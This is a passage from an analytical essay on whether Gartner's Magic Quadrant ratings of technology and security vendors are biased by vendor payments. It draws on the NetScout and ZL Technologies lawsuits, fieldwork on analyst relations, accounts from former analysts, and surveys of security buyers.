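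The emails show that Gartner's staff wanted NetScout's business. In January 2013 Jonah Kowall, a research vice president who later co-wrote the chart, told Julie Dempster, Gartner's account executive for NetScout, that he did not understand why the company bought no advisory services. He also complained that its analyst relations were potentially the worst of any vendor he dealt with. In July Dempster described an advisory day as "so key for us to gain exposure and further licensing and engagements". Her motive was plainly commercial, but Kowall's is less clear, because analysts also find it harder to rate a large vendor they seldom hear from.

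### The drafts of December 2013

NetScout accepted Gartner's invitation to take part in the evaluation and returned the questionnaire on October 1. Two months later, NetScout's place on the chart changed twice in four days.

| Date | Event | NetScout's place in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| December 2 | Kowall sends colleagues a draft of the chart | Leaders |
| December 3 | NetScout tells Dempster that it will not take part in an advisory day | |
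| December 4 | Kowall sends a revised draft | On the line between Leaders and Challengers |
| December 5 | Kowall sends another draft, after changing some weights | Challengers |

In the last of these emails, Kowall wrote that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control". NetScout rose on Ability to Execute but moved left on Completeness of Vision, which took it further into the Challengers quadrant. Several Gartner colleagues who reviewed the draft asked why NetScout was not a Leader.

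The order of events fits NetScout's theory that Gartner punished it for refusing the advisory day, but other details in the same emails fit it poorly. Kowall had known since at least January that NetScout bought no advisory services, and he still put it among the Leaders on December 2. On December 4, a day after the refusal, he wrote that NetScout and another vendor "should technically be leaders here, or at least on the line". An analyst who wanted to punish NetScout would be unlikely to argue for a better place. NetScout had sent its refusal to Dempster, and the judges mentioned no evidence that Kowall knew about it before he revised the chart.

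His phrase "better control" is ambiguous. He may have wanted to control where particular vendors landed, or only to spread them out more sensibly on the chart. Large changes between drafts would not be surprising, because this was Gartner's first chart of the market and the analysts had no earlier edition to compare it with.

NetScout saw the draft in January 2014 and objected in detail to its score for vision. Kowall asked for specific changes to the text before a final call, but NetScout suggested none and the call never took place. Its chief executive, Anil Singhal, then told Gartner's ombudsman that he would sue unless Gartner named NetScout the leading vendor or removed it from the report. Gartner published the chart with NetScout still among the Challengers. This shows that a large vendor's threat failed in one case, but not whether money influenced the ratings.

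### How new weights can move a vendor

Changing the weights can turn a Leader into a Challenger even if its product and scores stay the same. Suppose the Vision axis has only two criteria, product strategy and innovation, each scored from 1 to 5, with the dividing line at 3. Vendor A scores 4 for product strategy and 2 for innovation, and Vendor B scores the reverse. Both do well on execution, so each is a Leader if it falls to the right of the line and a Challenger if it falls to the left.

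If product strategy has a weight of w and innovation has the rest, the positions are:

Vendor A = 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w

Vendor B = 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

| Weight on product strategy (w) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 (Leader) | 2.6 (Challenger) |
| 0.5 | 3.0 (on the line) | 3.0 (on the line) |
| 0.4 | 2.8 (Challenger) | 3.2 (Leader) |

Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.4 reverses the order of the two vendors. A vendor that scored 4 on both criteria would stay at 4 whatever the weights, so re-weighting matters most to vendors that have uneven scores and are already close to the line.

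An analyst who has seen the scores can choose weights that produce a particular result. Any weight below 0.5 makes Vendor A a Challenger, and a reader who sees only the finished chart cannot tell whether the analyst chose 0.4 because innovation matters more or to make Vendor A a Challenger. Gartner's practice of setting the weights early should prevent this, but Kowall changed them after circulating two drafts.

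Analysts can also have honest reasons for changing the weights late. If a first draft puts a vendor with an obviously outdated product among the Leaders, the weights may be wrong, and keeping them would serve readers badly. Publishing both sets of weights with the reason for the change would let readers judge whether it was justified.

### The evidence for Gartner

NetScout's main difficulty was that the two vendors that had spent the most on Gartner's consulting ranked level with NetScout or below it on the chart. NetScout's expert witness found a correlation between spending and rank only by leaving both of them out. The expert defended the omission by pointing to their higher places in other Magic Quadrants, but the trial court called it "manipulation of evidence", and the Connecticut Supreme Court agreed.

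The judges also found an innocent explanation for the drafts. Almost all the vendors' positions worsened as the analysts adjusted the chart, while NetScout's position relative to the others stayed roughly the same. None of the emails linked an adjustment to what a vendor had spent. This is good evidence that the analysts did not single NetScout out. The change could still do harm, because if every vendor moves left by the same amount, those near the dividing line lose the label "Leader" even though the order of the vendors is unchanged.

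NetScout's other evidence was weaker. NetScout cited documents in which Gartner's staff called it a leader, but all except one referred to its market share, and a Challenger can also have a large market share. Singhal testified that an analyst had advised NetScout to spend more on marketing, and that he took this as "code" for buying more from Gartner. The judges read it as ordinary advice. They added that Gartner publicly disclosed that some vendors it rated bought its consulting, so readers could take this into account.

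The ranks of the two biggest spenders rule out a system in which paying more always gets a vendor a better rank, but they are much weaker evidence against a modest bias. Suppose one vendor deserves 50 points but receives 55 because it is a good client, while a rival that buys nothing deserves and receives 60. The client still ranks lower, despite the five extra points. A correlation between spending and rank would not have proved NetScout's case either. Large vendors can afford more consulting and also tend to do well on criteria such as overall viability, so spending and rank could rise together without favouritism.

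A better test would follow the same vendors across many charts and several years to see whether their positions improved after they began to spend more. It would resemble the comparison of bond ratings before and after S&P began to charge issuers. NetScout had little chance to run such a test. Gartner had resisted handing over most of its communications about NetScout's placement, according to CMSWire's *Gartner Tries to Protect Its Magic Quadrants*. The trial court then barred NetScout from seeking evidence about Gartner's relationships with other companies, their payments and how Gartner treated them.

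The Connecticut Supreme Court discussed this restriction in a footnote. NetScout had not challenged it on appeal or explained what further information it needed, and it already knew the total amounts that other vendors had paid for consulting. Since NetScout had the burden of proof, these are good reasons for a court to reject the argument. The restriction matters more to anyone who wants to know whether payment affects Gartner's ratings in general. The case tested the claim on one chart, with payment totals but without the internal discussions of the vendors that paid.

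### Who read the 2014 report

The case also produced rare figures on how widely a Magic Quadrant is read. Gartner made the 2014 report available to 40,000 subscribers, and more than 4,000 of them viewed it. Vendors bought 2,000 paper copies and online reprints that readers viewed about 18,700 times.

The figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts subscribers and the second counts views, and one person may open a reprint several times. If each of the 4,000 subscribers opened the report once, about 82% of online views were of reprints, which vendors had paid for. Those vendors were probably pleased with their places on the chart. The reprints also included NetScout's rating, so NetScout's rivals were in effect paying to show its prospective customers that it was only a Challenger.

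These numbers are strong evidence that vendors can buy distribution, at least for this report, but no evidence that they bought their places in it. A firm that hopes to sell reprints has a reason to name some Leaders, but it has a reason to favour a particular vendor only if it expects that vendor to spend more on reprints than others would.

### NetScout's later ratings

NetScout declined to take part in the next report, and Gartner rated it anyway in February 2015. According to Hill, Jim McNeil, a NetScout marketing executive, objected that Gartner should not imply a like-for-like comparison between vendors that had supplied information and one that had not. Gartner did print a footnote saying that NetScout had declined. McNeil had a point, because the rule against withdrawal can leave analysts with less information about some companies on a chart.

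CRN's *Here's Who Made Gartner's 2016 Magic Quadrant For Network Performance Monitoring* (2016) reported that NetScout became a Leader that year and ranked first of 15 vendors for vision. NetScout had complained about its vision score two years earlier. Solutions Review's *What's Changed* (2019) recorded that it was also a Leader in 2018 and 2019. Its lawsuit was still under way in all three years.

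If Gartner punished vendors that challenged it, NetScout would have been an obvious target, so its rise counts against the cruder version of the charge. But NetScout also bought a $2.3 billion communications business in 2015, which widened its product range and gave the analysts a legitimate reason to rate it more highly. The lawsuit may also have made them more careful. The later charts don't show which of these explains the rise, or whether the 2014 rating was fair when Gartner published it.

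### ZL Technologies and the fifteen criteria

ZL initially complained that Gartner gave too much weight to sales and marketing, which favoured companies with large budgets for both. Gartner had rated ZL a Niche Player every year since 2005, while it always rated Symantec, a much larger competitor, a Leader. ZL claimed that its software searched archives more than a thousand times faster than Symantec's.

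Gartner did not dispute that ZL had a good product. Its 2009 report praised ZL's fast search and satisfied large customers, and the 2008 edition warned that ZL was "primarily a product and engineering-focused company" that needed more visibility and wider sales channels. ZL said the praise was impossible to reconcile with its place on the chart. The two are consistent if the chart mostly measures things other than product quality, and ZL conceded that it had scored poorly on marketing, sales and geographic strategy.

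In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2009), Judge Jeremy Fogel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed ZL's first complaint. ZL had called Gartner's chart "highly subjective", which helped Gartner because American law protects opinions from defamation claims. In its second attempt, ZL argued instead that its placement was a statement of fact, and quoted a Gartner vice president who had described the method as a "rigorous mathematical model".

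The judge rejected this as well. Fogel (2010) explained in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* that a model that combines subjective scores using subjective weights still produces an opinion. The same is true of the invented chart above. Its arithmetic is exact, but nobody can prove that the true weight of product strategy is 0.7 rather than 0.4.

ZL's amended complaint also alleged that vendors paid $25,000 or more for a basic annual subscription to get time with analysts, then used what they learned to tailor their presentations. This is a charge of buying access, and ZL's own history shows that access had limits, since ZL had also paid for analysts' time and remained a Niche Player.

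The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* in a short 2011 decision that does not bind later courts. The judges noted that only one of the fifteen criteria directly concerned a vendor's product or service, and that nothing indicated that Gartner had tested the products. In its own court papers, Gartner had described its assessments as based on "subjective responses from vendors and their references, not verifiable testing".

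The most useful fact for buyers in either case may be that Gartner defended the chart by stressing that it did not rest on verifiable measurements of the software. Its lawyers did not defend reading "Leader" to mean "works best." However, the statement concerned email archiving in 2009, and Gartner now requires endpoint security vendors to have taken part in public tests.

### Why a ruling of opinion leaves bias open

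A company that sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact. An opinion that doesn't imply one can't support a claim, however unfair it is. Judges distinguish fact from opinion by looking at the statement's context, its wording and whether anyone could prove it true or false.

NetScout came closer than ZL to overcoming this rule. The trial judge thought some of the 2014 report was factual, including the description of Challengers as "currently struggling to deal with new technical demands". NetScout still lost in the trial court because the judge treated it as a public figure, which meant it had to show that Gartner knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Connecticut Supreme Court instead held that all the disputed statements were opinions, too vague and comparative for anyone to verify.

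Fogel noted that "an inherent economic bias" does not remove the protection of pure opinion, and the Connecticut judges likewise wrote that a conflict of interest would not make Gartner's statements defamatory. Gartner would therefore have won on this ground even if its analysts had quietly favoured their best clients, so the rulings do not show whether they did.

The Connecticut judges also ruled on the evidence, holding that NetScout had not produced enough for a jury to find that Gartner sold favourable ratings. This is modest evidence against the charge for the 2014 chart, though there were limits on what NetScout could investigate. ZL's case produced no such ruling. Fogel assumed that ZL's factual allegations were true and asked only whether they would be enough to win, so nobody tested them. In his first ruling, he had remarked that bias might explain a flawed method.

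Gartner won in court, but the judges did not affirm that its research was independent or objective. They compared a rater's claims of objectivity to puffery, the vague self-praise that the law does not expect anyone to rely on, and wrote that reasonable buyers know comparative ratings "cannot be strictly objective". Gartner described its victories in broader terms. After the trial court's decision, Gartner (2017) stated that influence over its research "is not, and has never been, for sale". After NetScout's time to seek a further appeal ran out, Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research".

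The protection may be narrower for other raters and other plaintiffs. The Connecticut Supreme Court noted that some courts had let fraud claims proceed against credit-rating agencies that falsely claimed to be objective. It thought credit ratings were different because people see them as technical predictions but expect product ratings to be subjective. It also left open whether someone other than a rated vendor, with a different kind of claim, might do better. Unlike a vendor, who can claim only that the rater misled someone else, an investor who loses money by relying on a rating can claim that the rater misled him.

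Tushnet, a legal scholar who commented on the first ZL ruling, noted that US Federal Trade Commission guidelines treat a hidden payment for an endorsement as potentially deceptive, even when the endorsement is only vague praise. A rating that was secretly a paid advertisement might therefore mislead buyers by appearing independent, even though the rating itself was an opinion. Gartner publicly discloses that it sells consulting to some rated vendors, which would make such a claim harder to bring. But buyers still cannot see which vendors on a chart are clients or how much each one spends.

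ZL had asked for remedies that would have addressed bias more directly than damages. According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Goes to Court*, ZL wanted Gartner to disclose the component scores and the industry to have an impartial ombudsman instead of a Gartner employee. With the scores and numerical weights, an outsider could redraw a chart and see which vendors' labels depended on small choices about weighting.

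### Disputes involving security vendors

Neither lawsuit concerned a security product. NetScout acquired a security-monitoring business, Arbor Networks, only in 2015. ZL compared its email-archiving products with those of Symantec, which also sold security software. Gartner used largely the same criteria and method that it applies to security, so the evidence on how analysts build a chart applies fairly well to security ratings. The evidence on payments applies less well, because it comes from a single chart of another market. A lack of similar suits by security vendors would not be reassuring either, since the rulings for Gartner give any vendor's lawyers a good reason to advise against suing.

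In the closest comparable dispute in security, CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint protection, sued the testing laboratory NSS Labs in February 2017 to stop it from publishing poor test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software. CrowdStrike accused the laboratory of unlawful access to the software, breach of contract, piracy and improper testing, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. A federal court in Delaware refused to block publication, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017).

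CrowdStrike paid NSS Labs for private tests in 2016 but ended the arrangement because it doubted their quality, after the tests had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through a reseller and tested it publicly. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that the companies settled in 2019 and that NSS Labs withdrew the results and apologised. NSS Labs conceded that the test was incomplete and that Falcon's prevention features had not been switched on.

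A test result, unlike a place on a Magic Quadrant, can be factually wrong. Falcon's prevention features were either on or off, and another laboratory could repeat the test with the right settings. This makes tests more useful to buyers, but it also gives an unhappy vendor more to sue over. The retraction doesn't prove that CrowdStrike was right about everything, because it was part of a confidential settlement and NSS Labs may have had other reasons to agree.

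In 2018 NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. It alleged that the vendors were using AMTSO's testing standard to shut out laboratories that did not follow it. CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play testing organization". NSS Labs dropped the suit in December 2019 but kept the right to bring it again (NSS Labs, 2019). An AMTSO board member told SearchSecurity (2019) that the suit had been "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". No court ruled on either accusation. If NSS Labs was right, the vendors could have influenced results by choosing their testers, without paying for a score.

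## What fieldwork and insiders report about how vendors respond

Most vendors that dislike a rating try to get a better one in the next edition rather than go to court. They do this through phone calls, briefings and conference dinners that leave no public record. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, have observed some of this, and several former Gartner analysts have written about it. Pollock and Williams's fieldwork mostly concerns business software rather than security products, and many of the other sources have a grievance or something to sell.

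### Gartner seen through a client's email

For *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool* (2009), Pollock and Williams studied Gartner largely through one of its clients, because analysts are guarded about their methods. An IT manager they call Sergio gave them access to his email account for a year. They read hundreds of messages between him, a Gartner analyst they call Bob and a software vendor they call SoftCo. They also questioned analysts at industry events and interviewed vendors and other customers.

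Their book *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) also uses interviews and observation to study Gartner and its competitors. According to the University of Edinburgh Business School's *Get our book on Gartner and its peers*, the analyst industry is worth $6 billion and has several hundred firms. A reviewer for an LSE blog, who had worked on IT projects as a manager at Lancaster University, recalled that people there kept quoting "Gartner" and that it took a while to realise this was a consultancy, not a colleague.

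Bob kept in touch informally with a circle of customers, often by phone or in quick chats at conferences, and they told him how their vendors were performing. An analyst who follows dozens of vendors in many countries could hardly keep up any other way. Pollock and Williams call what analysts learn from these conversations "community knowledge". Gartner's analysts combined it with what vendors submitted and gave each vendor between 1 and 3 points on each detailed criterion.

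But the analyst decides whom to call. An American IT director who had recently headed a SoftCo user group said the Gartner analyst for his sector had never contacted him. The director disliked the analyst and thought him unfair to SoftCo, so he was not neutral, but he knew the software well. Readers of the chart could not tell that Gartner had not asked him.

The study's central claim is that the Magic Quadrant shapes the market. At one conference, a senior Gartner analyst told IT staff that competing products now did much the same things, and that a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of a buyer's criteria. Vendors had begun to describe themselves in the same terms. A SoftCo executive wrote to Sergio that the company needed to move "North" on the chart's execution axis and "East" on its vision axis.

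### A customer with a reason to flatter

Sergio wanted SoftCo to put more people on a customer-management system it was building for his organisation. He knew that Gartner doubted SoftCo's ability to execute, so he told SoftCo's executives that Bob was following the project closely. He said SoftCo responded by "throwing in highly competent resources".

The rating also gave Sergio a reason to rush the launch. His team asked him to postpone it, but he feared that a delay would confirm Gartner's doubts and discourage SoftCo from investing in his sector. He pressed ahead even though he knew the software had not been adequately tested, but still missed the launch date. When the system went live, his team had to shut it down because of its faults. He told Bob that the project was "continuing to go really well" and that he had put off the launch to allow thorough testing.

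SoftCo's position hardly changed in the next chart. It rose slightly on Ability to Execute but overtook nobody, and Gartner wrote that its future in the sector depended on projects at two other customers. Bob had other evidence against Sergio's optimism. Another customer had told him that its SoftCo project was £2 million over budget before implementation started. He also knew that SoftCo had once had 10 people writing software for the sector, when small American competitors had 50 or 60.

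Because Bob could compare reports, a single misleading one did little damage. That protection is weaker when customers share a reason to mislead. Sergio hid the failed launch without being paid by SoftCo, because his organisation had committed itself to SoftCo's software and needed the vendor to keep developing it. Any customer that has just spent heavily on a product, including one the vendor offers as a reference, has a similar interest in the vendor's reputation.

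### How Gartner answers charges of bias

When Sergio defended SoftCo, Bob first quoted the customer that was over budget. Pollock and Williams saw this as Gartner's usual defence, that the analyst only passes on the judgement of the software's users. Gartner also pointed to its internal peer review as evidence that a rating reflects "collective expertise", and published its criteria to show that analysts follow rules instead of their own preferences.

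Several people at the vendor SoftCo, however, blamed one analyst for the company's poor ratings. A manager wrote that the company had disproved every sentence of the analyst's comments and had only made him more hostile. SoftCo plainly had an interest in saying so, but the complaint points to a real limit of peer review. An analyst's colleagues can spot a score that contradicts the text or looks odd beside a rival's, but they cannot easily tell whether the analyst called a fair selection of customers, because the sources are unnamed and the conversations informal.

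Pollock and Williams concluded that the ratings are not arbitrary, since Bob could defend his view in detail against a well-informed opponent. This is a fair reading of one long argument, but an analyst can defend a rating well and still be wrong. Gartner analyst Pia Orup Lund made a modest claim for the Magic Quadrant at a 2026 conference, saying that it "represents the Gartner opinion based on data", according to Influencer Relations' *Beyond the Dot*.

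Clients joked about possible flaws in the charts and then used them anyway. Pollock's summary for vendors, *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously* (2012), described the research as used but not believed. A vendor's sales may therefore depend on a rating that its customers distrust, which gives the vendor a reason to try to improve its rating whatever it thinks of the method.

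### The work of analyst relations

Large vendors employ specialists to manage their dealings with analysts, a job the industry calls analyst relations. *Conforming or transforming?* (Pollock, D'Adderio and colleagues, 2018) draws on about 300 hours of observed meetings, some 50 conference calls and webinars, and more than 60 interviews. The main research site was the Institute for Industry Analyst Relations, an association that represents about 60 of the largest technology vendors. Pollock joined its board, and one of his co-authors, Ludovic Leforestier, was a member. These ties gave the researchers access to private meetings, but many of their informants make a living from their ability to influence analysts and have reason to exaggerate it.

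The workload alone explains much of the specialisation. When Pollock and colleagues wrote, Gartner was producing about 230 Magic Quadrants a year, Forrester nearly 150 Waves and IDC about 100 MarketScapes. The largest vendors could appear in up to 100 ratings at once. Rockhold reported that Gartner planned to publish significantly more Magic Quadrants from 2026.

Analyst-relations staff begin by deciding which raters matter. Most teams sort analysts into three tiers and answer the top tier first. An analyst from outside Gartner recalled a briefing at which the vendor had reserved the whole front row for Gartner analysts, including some who did not cover the vendor. The consultancy Knowledge Capital Group plotted the analyst firms on its own "Mystical Box Chart", with labels such as "Talking Heads" and "Wannabees".

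The staff then build a profile of each important analyst, covering career, knowledge of the vendor and attitude towards it. One profile noted that a new IDC analyst was positive overall and had repeated the vendor's messages in public. The staff follow up with what the trade calls "touches", which may be formal briefings, long technical sessions, advisory days or meals with an executive. The term comes from marketing, where the rule of thumb is that a person acts on a message after seven or eight touches.

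Preparation for a particular chart starts several months ahead. The marketing director of one vendor that Gartner regularly named a Leader told Pollock and Williams that the questionnaire required a response of about 50 pages. Analyst-relations staff also rewrite what product developers say, because developers tend to explain how a product works while analysts want to hear which business problem it solves. A specialist who once worked for an analyst firm knows how little time an analyst will spend working that out. Security vendors also employ analyst-relations staff and former analysts. In a podcast about the Magic Quadrant, the security company Netskope presented its vice president for analyst relations alongside its field technology chief, a former Gartner analyst.

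Ben Tomhave, a former Gartner analyst, wrote in Security Boulevard's *The Thankless Life of Analysts* (2018) that what a vendor's reference customers praise or criticise often goes directly into the published report. He advised vendors to keep their customers happy and to make sure that the ones they name as references won't "trash" them. Keeping customers happy requires serving them well, but a vendor can avoid bad references just by choosing carefully which customers to name.

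When the draft arrives, vendors are supposed to correct factual errors. Duncan Chapple, the analyst-relations professional who reported Orup Lund's talk for Influencer Relations, writes that his colleagues routinely use this stage to dispute scores and lobby for a better position. He considers this a mistake because Gartner has a separate route for challenging the analysis. He recommends campaigning year-round to shape the analyst's opinion, and says the vendors that stay Leaders for a decade adjust their story each year to fit where the analyst thinks the market is going. Chapple does this work for a living and helps run a research group at Edinburgh that studies analysts, so he knows the practice well but is also promoting it.

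### Lobbying over what counts as a market

A vendor can also try to change the chart. One informant told Pollock and colleagues that his company had been missing from a Magic Quadrant. The company's staff used inquiries to find out what the analyst thought of it and what information the analyst lacked. They supplied that information, and the company appeared in the top right-hand corner of the next chart.

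The same man described persuading Gartner to create a new Magic Quadrant for a technology it had covered in a lesser format. He learned how much revenue and how many competing vendors Gartner required to treat a market as established, then worked with other vendors to show that theirs qualified. A vendor that helps define a new chart has a good chance of leading it, and an adviser told trainees in a webinar that "you can own a market if you redefine the category".

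These are the most striking successes in the study, and both come from one man who worked in public relations and was recalling his own achievements. He admitted that some "hefty vendors" had helped him with another new category. The researchers found that vendors often tried to improve their place in a chart but seldom managed to create a market. He was not alone in his ambition, though. A second study, *Ranking Strategy*, also found technology companies "owning a market" and "de-positioning a competitor".

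Analysts have their own reasons to redraw markets. By the researchers' count, a Magic Quadrant holds at most 25 vendors, a MarketScape 15 and a Wave 12. Pollock found that when a market has more vendors than a Magic Quadrant can hold, Gartner's analysts divide the market and name the parts instead of changing the chart. The new names then determine which products look normal. Pollock described a newcomer that lost a major contract after its unusual product received a critical review for not fitting the standard definition.

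The largest vendors also fund smaller analyst firms by commissioning research from them. An industry analyst told Pollock and colleagues that IBM had more than 80 people in analyst relations and spent millions of dollars a year, and that many small firms depended on that money. The analyst was a competitor of those firms and was giving an estimate. A vendor that Gartner and Forrester rate poorly can then point buyers to a friendlier opinion from one of these firms, much as a bond issuer shops for a rating.

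### Better products or better scores

Most of these responses change what analysts know or think. A few change what customers receive.

| What the vendor does | What customers get |
|---|---|
| Sends skilled staff to a project that an analyst is watching | Better service for that customer, perhaps at the expense of others |
| Adds offices or support hours to meet a criterion | A real service, useful to those who need it |
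| Corrects an analyst's factual mistake | The same product, with a more accurate rating |
| Describes the product in the analyst's vocabulary | The same product |
| Persuades Gartner to recognise a new market | The same product, with different rivals beside it |

SoftCo's effort for Sergio belongs in the first row, and it was a real improvement while it lasted. But it benefited a customer who was in contact with Gartner, and the attention also encouraged him to launch too early. An analyst who hears mainly from such customers will overestimate the service that other customers receive.

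Tomhave gives an example of the second row. Gartner kept one vendor out of the Leaders quadrant partly because it had not expanded into Europe and did not offer support around the clock. He thought this was arbitrary, since the product helped companies manage IT risk and compliance, and their business would not stop if it failed at night. He calls it "our product", so he evidently had a connection with the vendor and was not neutral. If he is right, the criteria rewarded real spending that did little for the customers who paid for it.

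The fieldwork probably understates improvements to products, because researchers who spend their time with analyst-relations staff see meetings and presentations but few engineering decisions. Vendors told Pollock and colleagues that they sometimes adjusted what they did to fit an important rating. Orup Lund says that Gartner raises its standards every year, so a Leader that doesn't improve will fall behind. Neither statement shows that the products worked better as a result, and none of these studies tested them.

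Correcting a rating is harder to classify. The public-relations man who filled the gaps in an analyst's knowledge may have made the chart more accurate, if his company deserved a place near the top. But even if every correction is honest, the chart as a whole can become biased towards the vendors that are best at making corrections.

### What former analysts say about money

Rich Mogull (2013), in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*, flatly denies that vendors can buy a rating. He spent seven years at Gartner before moving to Securosis, a security research firm, and says that no manager ever asked for a change to a chart because a client had spent more. He adds that many analysts disliked vendors so much that an attempt to buy favour was more likely to lower a score. He presents this as his own experience, which is limited to what one analyst could see.

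Mogull also describes an earlier abuse. Gartner used to pay analysts extra for strategy days, on which they advised a vendor in person, and some analysts effectively blackmailed vendors into buying more of them. Some were almost doubling their salaries. He says Gartner ended the payments in about 2001. His account suggests that personal incentives once corrupted dealings with vendors, even though the company had just as much reputation to lose then.

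He thinks money can still influence the process because paying clients get longer and more frequent calls. A strategy day lets a vendor build a personal relationship that can subtly affect an analyst over time. Tomhave agrees, writing that large vendors commonly buy a lot of analysts' time, including seminars in sunny places that he found "a bit suspect". Their marketing also prompts customers to ask Gartner about them, so analysts have to keep up with their products. He thinks Gartner does not manage the resulting bias effectively.

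Both men may be biased. Mogull's firm also sells research, and after leaving Gartner he helped some vendors through the Magic Quadrant process. Tomhave was frustrated at Gartner, which he says kept him writing about old topics, and he never wrote a Magic Quadrant. But either could have pleased an audience by saying that the ratings were for sale, so their denials deserve more weight than Gartner's. An intermediary had also offered to pay Tomhave for a blog post attacking analysts, on behalf of a vendor that apparently expected a poor rating. He refused, but the offer is a good reason to be wary of anonymous accusations too.

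Lydia Leong was still a Gartner analyst when she wrote *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (CloudPundit, 2012), so she had more reason to defend the company. She denied that client status matters and added that vendors that try to use their spending as leverage are likely to be laughed at. The attempt may also backfire, she wrote, because an analyst anxious to avoid any appearance of favouritism may examine every positive statement about the vendor more closely.

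The court record conflicts with parts of this testimony. Mogull calls analysts "totally walled off from the financial side", and Tomhave says their pay does not depend on sales. But according to the record in the NetScout case, Gartner counted revenue from advising vendors when it evaluated its analysts. Leong wrote in August 2012 that analysts generally prefer not to know about account executives' problems with vendors in a Magic Quadrant. Five months later, Jonah Kowall asked the account executive for NetScout why the company bought no advisory services.

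Differences in dates and wording may explain some of the conflict. Mogull had left Gartner by 2007, seven years before the NetScout chart, and a company can consider revenue in an annual appraisal without paying a commission. The judges had to read the record in NetScout's favour, but the court's account drew on Gartner's own documents and testimony, so on this point it is still better evidence than the recollections of people who worked elsewhere in the company.

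Vendors' complaints of a "Gartner Tax" make sense even if no rank is for sale, because vendors may still be paying for access. If clients get more of an analyst's attention, a vendor that stops paying risks losing ground to rivals that continue. When they all pay, each ends up roughly where it would have been if none had, minus the fees. Mogull, who insists that rank cannot be bought, uses the phrase "Gartner Tax" himself and says there is a reason for it. None of the former analysts estimates how much a score changes with extra contact.

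### What buyers say they rely on

Vendors would have little reason to do any of this if buyers could judge products for themselves. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on more than 100 confidential interviews, about half of them with chief information security officers, who run their companies' defences. About 90% of interviewees saw a problem with how well security technology works. One security chief said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". None of the interviewees could point to an agreed definition of what it means for the technology to work.

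Few buyers examined tools closely before paying for them. Only about 20% of the security chiefs mentioned penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and only a couple spent significant sums on it. One technology chief guessed that 80% of organisations don't really investigate whether a tool does its job, 19% check to some extent and 1% test it fully. Other interviewees broadly agreed with that guess.

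More than half of the security chiefs brought up advice from peers without prompting. One said that if a vendor has a good reputation, "or an analyst or peer recommends them", buyers assume the quality is acceptable. Debate Security concluded that vendors "optimize for what is being assessed" and avoid investing more in effectiveness than buyers can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this behavior, but the evidence here comes from interviews, not from measuring what vendors spent.

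Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for the lead researcher's time. About two-thirds of the participants favoured independent and transparent testing, which might benefit a vendor confident in its product. The interviewers asked open questions first, which reduces the risk that they steered the answers. They then presented their economic explanation, and every participant who saw a problem agreed with the explanation. That agreement is weaker evidence than what participants volunteered.

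A 2019 survey of 296 organisations by Valimail, itself a vendor, also found distrust of vendors. Bitdefender's *CISOs are skeptical about cybersecurity vendor claims, study shows* reports that 42% of respondents said security products deliver value "sometimes" but that this is difficult or impossible to prove. It also reports that 44% said most or all vendors hide their technology behind descriptions that are hard to understand.

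Surveys about the ratings disagree, roughly in line with who publishes them. Mimecast, an email-security company that Gartner named a Leader in 2025, published *Leveraging analyst reports in cybersecurity procurement*, which cites a LinkedIn poll in which 91% of IT leaders called analyst reports important. Elsewhere, the same page describes this as 91% of decision-makers "relying on them" to choose vendors. People can call a report important without relying on it, and a LinkedIn poll reaches only those who see it and choose to answer.

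In the newest survey, the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, and NOLA Marketing asked 320 security decision-makers at medium-sized and large companies what influences their purchases in 2026. By contrast with the earlier evidence, CIO Influence's *New Ponemon–NOLA Marketing Study Reveals What Influences Enterprise Cybersecurity Buyers* reports that peer validation and "research-backed content" now outweigh analyst influence and traditional vendor marketing. NOLA Marketing has an obvious interest in finding that the right kind of content persuades buyers, but the result fits the earlier interviews, in which peers also came up often.

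However, the influence of peers is hard to separate from that of analysts. A security chief who asks a colleague for advice may hear about a product that the colleague shortlisted from a Magic Quadrant, and would truthfully say in a survey that a peer was the main influence. Analysts in turn collect the opinions of customers. Gartner advises buyers to treat the chart as a starting point and to also use customer reviews and other research. Sergio's colleagues, who read his emails about SoftCo's place on the chart, could truthfully have said in a survey either that they distrusted the ratings or that they used them.

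## Whether rankings concentrate the market

If buyers use the charts even when they distrust them, a vendor missing from a chart may lose sales however good its product is. Critics conclude that ratings concentrate the market by shifting sales towards a few large vendors. They describe a loop in which large vendors qualify for the charts, being on the charts gets them onto buyers' shortlists, and the resulting sales help them qualify again. Gartner's published thresholds show fairly clearly who qualifies. There is much less evidence on how a rating affects sales, and the closest studies are about the funding and survival of startups.

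### How big a vendor has to be

Gartner's thresholds usually apply to a vendor's business in one market, not to the whole company. One such market is security information and event management (SIEM), software that collects records of activity across an organisation and searches them for signs of attack. To appear in Gartner's SIEM chart, a vendor needed more than $85 million in annual revenue from the cloud version of its product, or 500 customers using it (Gartner, 2025). Gartner measured size differently for three other security charts from 2025.

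| Market | What vendors sell | Minimum size | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection | Software that guards laptops, phones and servers | Over 7.5 million endpoints, with more than 500,000 in accounts larger than 500 seats | Gartner, July 2025 |
| Security service edge (SSE) | Cloud services that control staff access to websites and applications | Two of three: $40 million in annual revenue, 500 customers with over 1,000 seats each, 4 million seats | Gartner, May 2025 |
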